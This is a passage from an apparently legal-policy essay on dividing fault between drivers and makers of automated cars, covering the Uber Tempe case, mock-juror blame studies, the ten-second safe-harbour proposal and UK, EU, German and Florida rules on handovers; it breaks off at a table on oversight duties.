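The makers have some good replies. Many drivers choose to look away. McGee reached for his phone, and the makers could fairly say that research on fading attention doesn't explain that decision. The warnings are often explicit, and he had ignored many of them. If courts excused drivers like him, people would have less reason to be careful.

Robertson accepts that incentives matter on both sides. Reducing damages for a driver's negligence gives makers less reason to fix defects, a problem discussed in *Daly*. But ignoring her negligence strikes many people as unfair, and it could make useful systems too expensive to sell.

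The argument about incentives is strongest for deliberate choices. The threat of liability might persuade a driver to leave her phone in her bag, but it can't do much to prevent a lapse of attention she doesn't notice. It could still encourage her to take a break or switch the system off when she realises she is losing concentration. So it makes sense to assign a large share of the fault to drivers who decide to stop watching and a smaller share to those who try to watch and fail. Neither group should be held liable for risk that the maker could have removed with a better design.

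### The safety driver in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez was the human operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, and her prosecution is a good test of these distinctions. Within days of the crash, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and wouldn't rule out charges against Vasquez. Elish, writing before investigators had finished, thought it was reasonable to question whether Vasquez's job should have existed, given how badly people perform when they have to step in at the last moment.

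In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The claim that the driver agreed to watch is stronger here than in most cases. Uber was paying Vasquez to watch the road, so she wasn't like a customer who had believed an advertisement. She could also have intervened if she had been watching. Streaming a television show goes well beyond an involuntary lapse, even though the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, long enough for anyone's attention to fade.

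It was therefore fair to hold her responsible for failing to watch, and the offence she admitted, endangerment, fits that failure fairly well. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so her guilt didn't depend on whether she could have stopped the car after she looked up.

It is harder to defend convicting only Vasquez, because Uber's choices about emergency braking, alerts and staffing had added to the danger. Prosecutors could reply that criminal liability is hard to establish, and that companies usually answer for their designs in civil court. But Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash, so no jury compared its conduct with Vasquez's. A jury could reasonably have assigned Uber the larger share of the fault, because the company had created a job in which inattention was likely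 and then removed the safeguards that might have compensated for it.

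## How do ordinary people divide blame between driver and machine?

Because Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, no jury compared the company's conduct with its operator's. When a case like that goes to trial in the United States, jurors usually set each party's percentage of fault, so it matters whether people tend to blame humans more than machines. Even a slight bias could cost an injured driver a lot of money. Under a 51% bar, she recovers half her loss if the jury puts her share of the fault at 50% and nothing if it puts it at 51%. Lawyers also settle cases by predicting what a jury would do, so a bias can affect the many cases that never reach one.

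Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary crashes. Participants read one and then rate how much each party was to blame.

### When both drivers fail

The best-known experiments are by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They ran five studies between 2016 and 2019 with almost 5,000 people in the United States. In most of the vignettes, a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The primary driver drives, and the secondary driver watches and is supposed to step in if the primary driver makes a mistake. When the machine is primary and the human secondary, the car resembles a Tesla on Autopilot. When the roles are reversed, the machine resembles a safety system that takes over from a human in an emergency.

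The vignettes also vary who makes a mistake. In a missed intervention, the primary driver heads towards a pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to swerve, so both are at fault. In a bad intervention, the primary driver is on a safe course until the secondary driver steers the car into a pedestrian, so only the secondary driver is at fault.

Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100, both for blame and for how far that driver caused the death. The two ratings were similar, so the researchers combined them. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the average scores. These are from the first study, which had 786 participants:

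| Primary driver | Secondary driver | What went wrong | Human's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | Missed intervention | 77.7 | 53.4 |
| Machine | Human | Missed intervention | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| Human | Machine | Bad intervention by the machine | 19.3 | 83.9 |
| Machine | Human | Bad intervention by the human | 86.9 | 16.2 |

When both the human and the machine made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, by about 24 points if the human was driving and 16 if the human was monitoring. When only one made a mistake, they blamed that one, and they blamed a machine that steered into a pedestrian almost as much as a human who did the same. They went easier on the machine only when the human was also at fault.

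The second study supports this reading. A driverless car that hit a pedestrian scored 75.6, almost exactly as much as a human driving alone. When a human shared control and also failed, the machine's score fell to 59.5 or 48.5, depending on its role. But sharing control with a machine lowered the human's score by only three to six points.

The human got more blame even when the machine was the supervisor, so the human's duty to supervise is unlikely to be the reason. Participants also rated the two as about equally competent. Awad and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that people may be unsure what it means to blame a machine.

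Participants also didn't reason much like judges applying last clear chance. The secondary driver had the last opportunity to prevent the death, but this made little difference to the scores in most of the studies, and in the second study it lowered a driver's score by almost seven points.

### A much smaller gap in a national sample

For the first four studies, the researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money. The last study used a nationally representative sample of 2,000, which is closer to the population from which courts draw juries. It used the same vignettes as the fourth study, written to look like newspaper reports about a missed intervention. Awad and Levine report these differences between the human's score and the machine's:

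| Study of missed interventions | Participants | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| First | 786 | 16.9 points |
| Second (cars with two drivers) | 382 | 17.5 points |
| Fourth (newspaper style) | 375 | 10.7 points |
| Fifth (national sample) | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The researchers describe the fifth study as a replication. The difference in blame was statistically significant, and 33 of the 40 demographic groups they examined blamed the human more. But the difference was small, at 2.6 points out of 100, and it supports the claim in the paper's title much less strongly than the earlier studies do.

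A participant could give both drivers 100, so these scores are not shares of fault. Dividing each score by the total gives a rough conversion. By this measure, the human's share in the first study was 59 per cent when the human was driving and 56 per cent when the human was monitoring. In the national sample, the human's share was about 51 per cent, close to an even split.

### Blame for a driver who was slow to react

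In the vignettes described so far, the human could have swerved. Beckers and colleagues (2022) studied whether people blame a driver less if using the automation has made her less able to take over. They analysed answers from 238 people with driving licences. In their vignettes, a partially automated car has driven successfully for a long time when it suddenly requires its driver to take control. She fails to, and the car crashes.

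Each participant read one of five versions. The driver was paying attention, distracted for seconds, or distracted for minutes. The distracted drivers were either using the car's entertainment system or thinking about something else, such as dinner.

In every version, participants held the driver mainly responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, the manufacturer scored about 56 points below the driver on a 100-point scale, and the car about 65 points below. A distracted driver scored about ten points higher than an attentive one. But participants placed about the same blame on a driver whose mind had wandered as on one who had chosen to use the entertainment system, and the length of the distraction made no significant difference.

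Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower, and they thought less aware drivers were less able to take control. Yet they didn't blame distracted drivers any less, or shift the blame to the car or its maker.

Beckers and colleagues think this is a mistake, because a person's responsibility should match her ability to control what happens. Their argument works better for a driver whose mind wanders than for one who uses the entertainment system. A driver who chooses to stop watching has reduced her own ability to react, and under the reasoning in *Loach* that would not excuse her. Participants treated an involuntary lapse the same way, which is more troubling.

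The vignettes also described the distraction without stating that it made the crash unavoidable, so some participants may have thought the driver still had time to prevent it. And the researchers didn't tell participants how badly people tend to supervise machines, which an expert witness would probably explain at a trial. The few participants who mentioned human limits in their comments tended to hold the driver less responsible, although they may have been more sympathetic to begin with.

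People do take some account of control. *Human and machine drivers* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants held the human less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because they thought the human had less control. The two results are compatible if people notice how automated a car is but don't allow for a supervisor's attention fading. In that case, the maker of a supervised system has an advantage with a jury, because the steering wheel and pedals make it look as though the driver could have stepped in at any time.

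People assign some blame even to someone with no control over the car. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024), by the same three researchers, reports seven experiments with 2,668 people. The experiments compared the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi, after identical injuries to a pedestrian. None of the three was driving, but participants held the people in the driverless cars more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi. A jury might therefore place some blame on a driver who properly hands over to an unsupervised system, even if the law allowed her to look away.

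### Does the pattern hold in newer studies?

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants, using vignettes about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the vignettes, a human and a machine each acted autonomously, and neither supervised the other. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

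This suggests that the extra blame for humans may depend on the human and the machine sharing a task. It could also mean that people have become more used to holding machines responsible, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell. Older research on single drivers doesn't show a consistent bias in favour of machines either. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

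A survey of Japanese fire service staff is closer to the older pattern. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) asked 34 people at one fire station to imagine an ambulance that drives itself without the crew needing to touch the steering wheel or pedals. If it crashed on an ordinary journey, 21 would hold the crew most responsible, eight the system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. For emergency journeys, 19 still chose the crew, although the respondents trusted the system less in those conditions.

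The 18 who chose the crew both times assigned it about 85 per cent of the responsibility on average, which is high given that the crew might be in the back treating a patient. But the sample was tiny, and the survey didn't describe the crash, specify whether the crew could have intervened, or define the "operational responsibility" it asked about. Fire crews may have been expressing a professional norm that they answer for their vehicle, which wouldn't necessarily apply to a commuter. One respondent said they wouldn't use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while the system was driving.

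### Where does the machine's share go?

If a juror blames the car itself, that blame has to go to someone who can be liable. Nguyen and colleagues tested where it goes, using 199 American mock jurors and four cases about generative AI, including one in which a system deletes a company's data. After learning some basic negligence law, participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.

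Just over a third of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the AI couldn't bear fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim rather than to the deployer.

Much of this was rescaling, in which participants kept the other parties' shares in the same proportions. But in 27 per cent of the answers, the user or victim gained more than rescaling would explain. One participant first gave the victim 10 per cent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25 and the user's to 45, while the deployer's fell to 30.

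The same thing could happen after a car crash. Suppose a juror thinks the driver was 50 per cent to blame, the car 30 and the maker 20. If the juror counts the car's share as the maker's, the driver and the maker are each 50 per cent at fault. If the juror leaves the car out and rescales the other two shares, the driver's rises to 71 per cent. An injured driver would recover half her loss in the first case, but nothing in the second in a state with a 51 per cent bar. A judge could reduce this risk by telling jurors to count any fault they find in the car's behaviour as the maker's.

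Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people adjust their percentages to get around rules like the 51% bar. They explained such a rule to some participants and showed them a live calculation of who would pay what. In that group, 10 of 258 answers moved across the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who weren't told the rule. One participant cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid a bar on recovery, but otherwise gave the same explanation as before. A few jurors may therefore choose percentages to reach a particular outcome, though most people in this experiment didn't.

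### From vignettes to verdicts

These mock jurors did something closer to a real jury's task than participants in the driving studies did, because they learned some law and assigned percentages of fault. But they answered alone, while real jurors have to persuade one another. A group might correct one member's bias or reinforce a bias that most members share.

The driving vignettes also contain almost no evidence about design. A participant who reads that the car failed to swerve doesn't learn whether the maker knew about the problem, what a better system would have cost or how the maker advertised the car. The trial in *Benavides*, where the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver, was largely about questions like these. The vignettes show how people judge a crash they know little about. Jurors may start with similar judgments, but lawyers then have days or weeks to change their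 minds.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew the crashes were hypothetical, but they cite earlier research showing that this mostly affects how people themselves behave, and affects their judgments of others less. They expect juries to be too lenient with carmakers when the human and the machine both fail, and suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary to compensate. The small difference in the national sample does little to support this prediction, but the case for such rules doesn't have to depend on it.

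### Why juries might be hard on makers

Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), predict nearly the opposite. They expect jurors to be particularly harsh on the makers of automated cars, partly because people tend to exaggerate the danger of unfamiliar technologies. Hindsight also makes an unusual hazard look like something the maker should have foreseen.

Jurors may also punish a company for weighing safety against cost, even though every carmaker has to do so. In 1999, a jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors after a drunk driver hit one of its cars from behind, severely burning the people inside. The company had rejected a safer fuel tank that would have cost $8.59 more per car, and the jury saw an old internal memo comparing costs and benefits. This evidence about the company's choices seems to have mattered more to the jury than the driver's drunkenness.

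Another of their reasons is betrayal aversion. People react more strongly when a product meant to protect them causes harm, so advertising a car as exceptionally safe can backfire on the maker. Marchant and Bazzi think the greatest risk of punitive damages comes when jurors believe a company hid a problem or knew about one and failed to fix it.

They also list considerations that help makers. Jurors may be more forgiving if automated cars clearly prevent many crashes, or if the maker followed a credible safety standard. People also tend to count accidents without considering how much the cars were driven, which could help a maker whose cars crash rarely.

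Much of this concerns cars that drive themselves without supervision, where there may be no careless driver whose fault can be compared with the maker's. Hindsight can also hurt a driver, since a juror who knows a van was ahead will struggle to understand why she looked down. Many of the arguments are about punitive damages, which are separate from the division of fault.

That last point makes the two predictions easier to reconcile. Jurors could assign most of the fault to a careless driver and still be angry enough with the maker to punish it heavily, as the *Benavides* jury did. One verdict can't establish a pattern, but this one fits older research on how jurors treat companies. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study by Hans, which found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also more suspicious of injured people. Jurors may therefore be more skeptical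 of an injured driver who sues a carmaker than of a bystander who does.

### Nobody varied the time since the handover

None of these studies varied how recently control had passed to the machine, which is a serious gap in the evidence about a handover seconds before a crash. In the two-driver experiments, each driver keeps the same role throughout. In the vignettes by Beckers and colleagues, the car has already been driving for a long time. *Impact of Monitoring Requests on Publics' Assignment of Blame and Praise* (Kettle, McCarty and colleagues, 2023) examined whether requests to monitor a Level 3 car affect how people judge its driver after a collision or near miss, but a reminder to watch the road is different from a recent decision to hand over control.

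If a driver hands over just before reaching a stationary van, people may see this as similar to a bad intervention, because she did something unnecessary at a dangerous moment. Participants blamed bad interventions heavily. But participants who read about distracted drivers paid little attention to how long the distraction had lasted, so people may care just as little whether the handover came four seconds or ten minutes before the crash.

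An experiment could test this by describing the same crash to everyone but varying when the driver pressed the button. It should separately vary whether the van was already a visible hazard at that point, since participants might otherwise blame a late handover because they assume the driver could see the danger. The experiment would be more useful for predicting verdicts if participants learned the relevant law, divided the fault by percentage and discussed the case in groups. If people blamed the driver more for a recent handover even when the van stopped suddenly afterwards, judges would have good reason to warn jurors against treating the timing itself as evidence of carelessness.

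## Should the law set responsibility by the seconds since a handover?

A legislature could leave less of this judgment to jurors by setting a number of seconds in law. One party would be responsible until the time ran out, and the other would be responsible afterwards. The best-developed proposal comes from William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety. They would set a period for takeovers, when a person takes control from the AI, but their proposal leaves open what should happen after a person hands control to it.

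### Four modes and a computer driver

*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) bases its rules on four operating modes. *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2022) had already argued that the SAE levels mostly reflect an engineer's view, while the public needs to know what the person in the car has to do. The table combines the two papers' versions of the modes.

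| Mode | What happens | Who is responsible for careful driving |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A trained safety driver watches technology that may behave dangerously | The company running the test |
| Autonomous | The car drives without human attention | The maker |
| Supervisory | The car steers but relies on a person to watch or take over | The maker while the computer steers, with rules for returning responsibility to the person |
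| Conventional | A person steers, perhaps with help from cruise control or emergency braking | The person |

Supervisory mode includes both Level 2 and Level 3, so it ignores the line between supervised and unsupervised automation that matters so much elsewhere.

*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023) defines a "computer driver" as a computer that exerts sustained control over a car's steering. Since a computer can't be careless in the ordinary sense, *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) offers legislatures a draft statute that treats it as if it could. Under this statute, a computer driver is negligent if it takes less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) adds that the comparison is with a reasonable driver, who may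 be better than the average one, and that the manufacturer is responsible for the computer's negligence.

The proposal would make ordinary claims much simpler. Suppose a car runs a red light while steering itself and hits a cyclist. In a product liability claim, the cyclist may need experts to work out what was wrong with the software. Under the proposal, he could win by showing that a human who drove that way would have been negligent.

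There is also a constitutional reason for the fiction. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. If the law treated a driving system only as equipment, responsibility for these rules could shift from the states to the federal government. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, want to avoid that shift.

### The ten-second safe harbour

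Under Koopman's proposal, the duty of care can return to the person if the computer asks her to take over or if she ignores warnings from the system that monitors her attention. In either case, she would have a ten-second safe harbour before the duty became hers again, according to AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*. The draft statute rules out fault as a matter of law for part of the takeover period, so a jury couldn't assign her even 1 per cent for what she did then.

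That is a large change from Koopman's 2022 version, in which a person supervising automation was responsible for safety unless the car was defective.

The proposal still expects supervisors to pay some attention. In Koopman's summary, they must intervene when a person would reasonably know to do so. If a driver sees her car heading for a parked fire engine, she can't just wait for a warning.

Much depends on how courts would read that obligation. George McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, was reaching for his phone and didn't know that the road was about to end. If the obligation covered only what a driver noticed, a driver could escape it by looking away. Courts would do better to ask what McGee would have known if he had been watching, as they would under *Loach*. The safe harbour would then protect him only for the 1.65 seconds after Autopilot shut itself off, when he could have done very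 little.

### Handing over a situation that is already lost

Widen and Koopman say their transition rules govern transfers from machine to human. A handover from human to machine would fall under Koopman's basic rule that the computer driver has the duty of care while it is steering. Read literally, this rule gives the maker that duty as soon as the system starts to steer, even if the van is only 25 metres ahead.

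The maker can owe a duty without breaching it. If no careful driver could have stopped in 25 metres, the computer wasn't negligent for failing to stop. The person who pressed the button had the duty until that moment, and she breached it if she was approaching the van without looking. The basic rule doesn't cancel her earlier negligence, so the proposal can reach a sensible result without a special period for handovers.

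If the law compares the system with a human driver, jurors might imagine an attentive human who had been driving all along and would have braked much earlier. The maker would then be at fault for a crash that its system had no chance to prevent. It seems fairer to compare the system with a human who takes control at the same moment it does.

But that human may be too low a standard. In the earlier two-second handover, a person who needed 1.5 seconds to respond would have hit the truck at about 26 metres a second, while the system could have cut the speed to about 16. A system that braked as late as the person would meet the standard, even though braking a second earlier could have made the crash much less severe. An injured person could still claim the system was defective, which is a good reason to keep product liability alongside the new rule, as Koopman intends.

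Starting the comparison at the handover could also be too generous to the maker. The car's cameras may have been tracking the van while the person was still driving, so the system wouldn't need time to detect it. The test in a handover statute should therefore be what a reasonably designed system could have done from the moment it took control, using whatever its sensors had already detected.

### What the United Kingdom has enacted

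The UK's Automated Vehicles Act protects people from prosecution, while the 2018 Act described earlier deals with compensation. The protection is in the part of the new Act titled *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), which defines a "user-in-charge" as someone in a position to control an authorised vehicle but not controlling it because its self-driving feature is on. This person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the driving instead, as Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. The user-in-charge still counts as the driver for other purposes, so the immunity doesn't protect someone who is unfit to drive.

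The scheme in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) excludes supervised automation, because it covers a car only if nobody needs to monitor the car or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately.

The immunity ends once the car has issued a transition demand and the transition period has run out. The Act doesn't set the period in seconds. It requires the government to set conditions designed to make the period "long enough" for the person to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and it must also deal safely with a person who never responds. If the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response, the person keeps their immunity for what results, even after the period ends.

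The Act also covers a driver who takes over from a car that has put her in an impossible position. Suppose the car swerves into the wrong lane and she grabs the wheel a second before it hits someone. She is no longer the user-in-charge at impact, but she commits no offence if what the car did caused the collision. She loses this protection if her own driving after the takeover was also a cause and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This answers a point Widen and Koopman made in Jurist's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), that even ten seconds may not help if the car hands back control in an unrecoverable position.

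Under the Act, a person who hands over control commits an offence if, when she switched the feature on, it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the state of the vehicle made it dangerous to use. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A loose load on the roof could count, but a stationary van in the road ahead wouldn't, because the offence covers only the vehicle's own state.

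Even so, a driver who hands over just before hitting a van probably couldn't use the immunity to excuse her earlier driving. The immunity covers acts that take place while she is the user-in-charge, and she wasn't yet the user-in-charge when she approached the van too fast or without looking. Whether the Act protects her therefore depends on when she was careless, not on how long before the crash she handed over.

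None of this protected anyone as of June 2026. A person can be a user-in-charge only of an authorised vehicle, and Part 1 of the Act, which contains the power to authorise vehicles, was not yet in force.

### Ten seconds in Europe, none in Florida

The ten-second figure matches UN Regulation 157, which sets approval conditions for systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision. After a transition demand, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself, though it can begin sooner if it has a severe fault. The regulation first limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes while bringing the car to a stop.

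Regulation 157 sets requirements for how makers build the car but doesn't determine who is at fault. A driver who responds after eight seconds has met the car's deadline, but a national court could still ask whether she should have responded sooner.

Germany's Road Traffic Act sets no fixed number of seconds for taking back control. Since 2017 it has allowed a driver to turn her attention away from the road while an approved system drives, provided she stays ready to take over. The system must warn her early enough, and she must then take control "without delay". In German law that means without culpable delay, so a driver who was reading gets some time to look up. She must also take over without a warning if she should recognize from obvious circumstances that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. The vehicle's keeper is strictly liable to injured people in any case, so a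 victim usually doesn't have to wait for a court to decide whether the driver was too slow.

American states have mostly tried to define who is operating the car. In 2018, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, listed California, Colorado, Florida, Georgia and Nevada as states that treated whoever caused the system to engage as the driver. Florida reversed its rule the following year, and its traffic code now treats an engaged automated driving system as the operator, whether or not anyone is in the car. The new rule covers only systems that can do all of the driving, so it doesn't apply to supervised automation such as Autopilot.

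Both kinds of definition depend on whether the system is engaged. In Florida, a person stops being the operator as soon as an unsupervised system takes control, and becomes the operator again as soon as it disengages. For traffic offences, this works like a safe harbour of zero seconds. It also makes the system the operator, even though the system can't pay anything. Koopman complains that computer drivers aren't legal entities and that some state laws deflect accountability from the companies behind them.

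| Rule | When responsibility returns after a transition demand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Widen and Koopman's proposal | After ten seconds | Not law |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | When a "long enough" period ends | Authorisation scheme not in force in June 2026 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Leaves fault to national law, but requires at least ten seconds' warning in normal cases | In force in countries that apply it |
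| German Road Traffic Act | When the driver has had time to respond without culpable delay | In force |
| Florida traffic code | When the system disengages | In force |

### Proving when control changed hands

A rule based on the seconds since a handover requires a reliable record of when the handover happened. Germany requires cars with automated driving systems to store the time and position whenever control passes between person and system, and whenever the system asks the driver to take over. Regulation 157 requires a similar record. The UK Act requires the government to define how each feature engages and disengages so that it is possible to establish which feature was on at any given moment.

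Such a definition matters because some handovers include a stand-by stage, so a statute would have to choose between the button press and the start of steering. Timestamps can also be imprecise, because Regulation 157 requires them only in whole seconds. If a log drops the fractions, it can misstate the interval between two events by almost a second, so a handover just over nine seconds before a crash could be recorded as ten seconds before it.

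American crash reporting uses a wider window. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Koopman told Congress that companies should also have to collect data from serious events within the same window. In its own safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on within five seconds of impact. Tesla would therefore leave a crash out of its Autopilot figures if the system switched off six seconds before impact, but would still have to report the crash to NHTSA if it met the other conditions.

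These windows are meant for counting crashes, and neither would make a good rule for dividing fault. A driver who took control from the system 25 seconds before a crash normally had plenty of time to steady the car, but her crash should still be recorded in a database because the data might reveal a pattern.

The windows do keep a crash in the statistics when the system switches off at the last moment. In June 2022, NHTSA described 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. Both windows would include a crash that soon after the system switched off.

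A system might switch off just before a crash because it has detected something it can't handle, or because the driver has just braked or grabbed the wheel. The timing therefore doesn't prove, as some people suspected, that Tesla designed its system to switch off so that the company could blame the driver. Whatever the reason, the driver can't do much in less than a second, and a safe harbour would correctly stop a jury from blaming her for not reacting in time.

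NHTSA also found that, in crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. A supervising driver should have been watching during that time. A ten-second safe harbour counted back from the crash would excuse her for all eight seconds. Widen and Koopman's version runs forwards from the warning, so she could still be criticised for earlier inattention.

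### Who suffers if the log is missing?

The burden of proof is important because the maker usually controls the data. Under the UK Act, a person who claims immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended. She may need the maker's log to do so. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share information, and regulations should ensure that an accused driver can get it.

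The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for people without access to the data to prove a defect. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

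In *Benavides*, a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist. Under the directive, if a maker failed to disclose such data when required to, a court would presume that its product was defective.

The presumptions help establish that the maker is liable but don't set anyone's percentage of the fault. The directive lets courts reduce damages when the injured person was also at fault, but not just because someone else contributed, so a bystander could recover in full from the maker even if the driver had handed over carelessly. The EU has no specific rule about handovers. Mondaq's *Who's liable when AI takes the wheel* notes that the EU's AI Act contains no specific civil liability rules for automated driving, and that a proposed directive on AI liability was withdrawn in early 2025.

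### Certainty or case-by-case judgment

Widen and Koopman argue that if legislatures leave these questions to the courts, legal certainty will come slowly and results may differ from state to state. They also worry that makers will use the complexity of shared control to avoid blame, because a company can nearly always point to something the human might have done.

A rule known in advance also helps drivers. A court can currently hold a driver criminally liable for what a Level 3 car does while she is watching a film, regardless of what the manufacturer's manual told her. Widen and Koopman point out in Jurist that this should worry companies trying to sell such cars.

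Koopman told Congress that Mercedes launched its Level 3 system in Europe first because Regulation 157 gave it certainty. That regulation governs whether a car may be sold, not who pays after a crash, so the example is better evidence for clear approval rules than for a fixed period of liability.

Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) makes the opposite case. In this testimony against bills that would have assigned liability for automated vehicles, the free-market think tank argues that courts can adapt existing law, that no evidence shows that law is inadequate, and that legislators should wait for litigation to reveal any gaps. Robertson also thinks existing product liability law can hold makers partly responsible, though she is much more critical of how they treat drivers.

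The case for waiting is weaker because litigation has produced few answers. Many of the most useful cases have settled. The verdict in *Benavides* came more than six years after the crash, and it didn't show how much the timing of McGee's actions mattered to the jury.

The certainty of a fixed time limit is less useful if the number is wrong. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that automated driving can go from fine to a fatal crash within seconds, while someone who has mentally tuned out may need tens of seconds to understand the road again. Ten seconds is therefore too short for some drivers and longer than many emergencies last. That is tolerable for a safe harbour, because its end only allows a court to ask whether the driver should have done better, and doesn't itself make her guilty.

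### Would either side pass control just in time?

If responsibility moved as soon as control did, each side would have a reason to hand over control just before a crash. A ten-second safe harbour for the driver largely removes the maker's reason, because the maker could avoid responsibility only if its system warned her more than ten seconds ahead. A warning that early is useful to her.

The maker could instead send a transition demand at the slightest doubt, so that the ten seconds would often run out before anything went wrong. Koopman's 2022 proposal has a good answer. A car should never force a person to take control, and an autonomous car that can't continue should stop somewhere reasonable by itself. The UK Act moves in the same direction by keeping the driver immune when the car fails to deal safely with an unanswered demand.

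A matching rule for handovers might keep the driver responsible for ten seconds after she pressed the button, so she would gain nothing by pressing it at the last moment. But if the rule also protected the maker for those ten seconds, the maker would have less reason to build a system that brakes in that time, when braking might still save someone.

The argument for protecting people after they take over is that they are slow to understand what is happening. The system in the earlier examples needs only half a second, so a safe harbour for it would have to be about that short. Courts can allow for half a second without a statute.

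### One handover at nine seconds and another at eleven

Suppose the law made the driver solely responsible for crashes within ten seconds of a handover and the maker solely responsible after that. Two cars with supervised automation are travelling at 108 km/h, each towards a stationary truck. One driver hands over control nine seconds before impact, 270 metres from the truck, and the other does so eleven seconds before, 330 metres away. Both drivers look at their phones, and neither system brakes.

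Under the earlier assumptions, a driver has to start responding about 3.6 seconds before impact to stop in time, and the system about 2.6 seconds.

| Handover | Time for the driver to start responding | Time for the system to start responding | Who pays under the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds before impact | 5.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds | The driver |
| 11 seconds before impact | 7.4 seconds | 8.4 seconds | The maker |

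In both crashes, the driver and the system each had ample time to act and didn't. Yet a difference of 60 metres in where the driver pressed the button moves the whole loss from the driver to the maker. If anything, the driver who pressed it earlier did worse, since she ignored the road for longer.

The rule gives a stranger result if the driver who handed over at nine seconds had a clear road and kept watching, and a truck pulled across her lane two seconds before impact. Neither she nor the system could have stopped in time, though the system could have braked and made the crash less severe. She would still pay for everything, while the driver who ignored a visible truck for eleven seconds would pay nothing.

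The ten-second safe harbour also creates a cutoff for takeovers, but a less harmful one. If a car issues a transition demand nine seconds before a crash, the driver is fully protected. If it does so eleven seconds before, her duty returns with one second left, too late to stop. A court that judged only that last second could blame her at most for failing to soften the crash. Even if it expected her to be ready to brake as soon as the safe harbour ended, in practice it couldn't blame her for failing to stop unless the crash came at least about 12 seconds after the demand. Her responsibility would therefore increase gradually, and she wouldn't bear the whole loss as soon as the ten seconds passed.

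Legislators who wanted some certainty about handovers could have courts presume that a driver who handed over less than ten seconds before a crash could already see the hazard, unless she showed that it appeared later. In the example, video of the truck pulling across would clear the careful driver. The maker is likely to hold that video, so the presumption should lapse if the maker fails to produce it. A driver who handed over eleven seconds before the crash shouldn't be immune, since the maker could still prove that the truck was in plain view.

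## What do these rules imply for human oversight of AI outside cars?

In most workplaces, an organisation stands between the person using an AI system and the system's maker. A hospital, for example, buys the software, decides who will use it and sets their workload. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls such an organisation a deployer. Unlike a private motorist, the operator in Tempe was working for a deployer, Uber.

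### Duties before, at and after a handover

The car cases suggest giving each party the duties it can realistically carry out at each moment. In the table, the operator is the person who hands over control.

| Moment | Party | Duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Operator | Check that the system suits the task and that no danger is already under way | She can see the situation and still has control of it |
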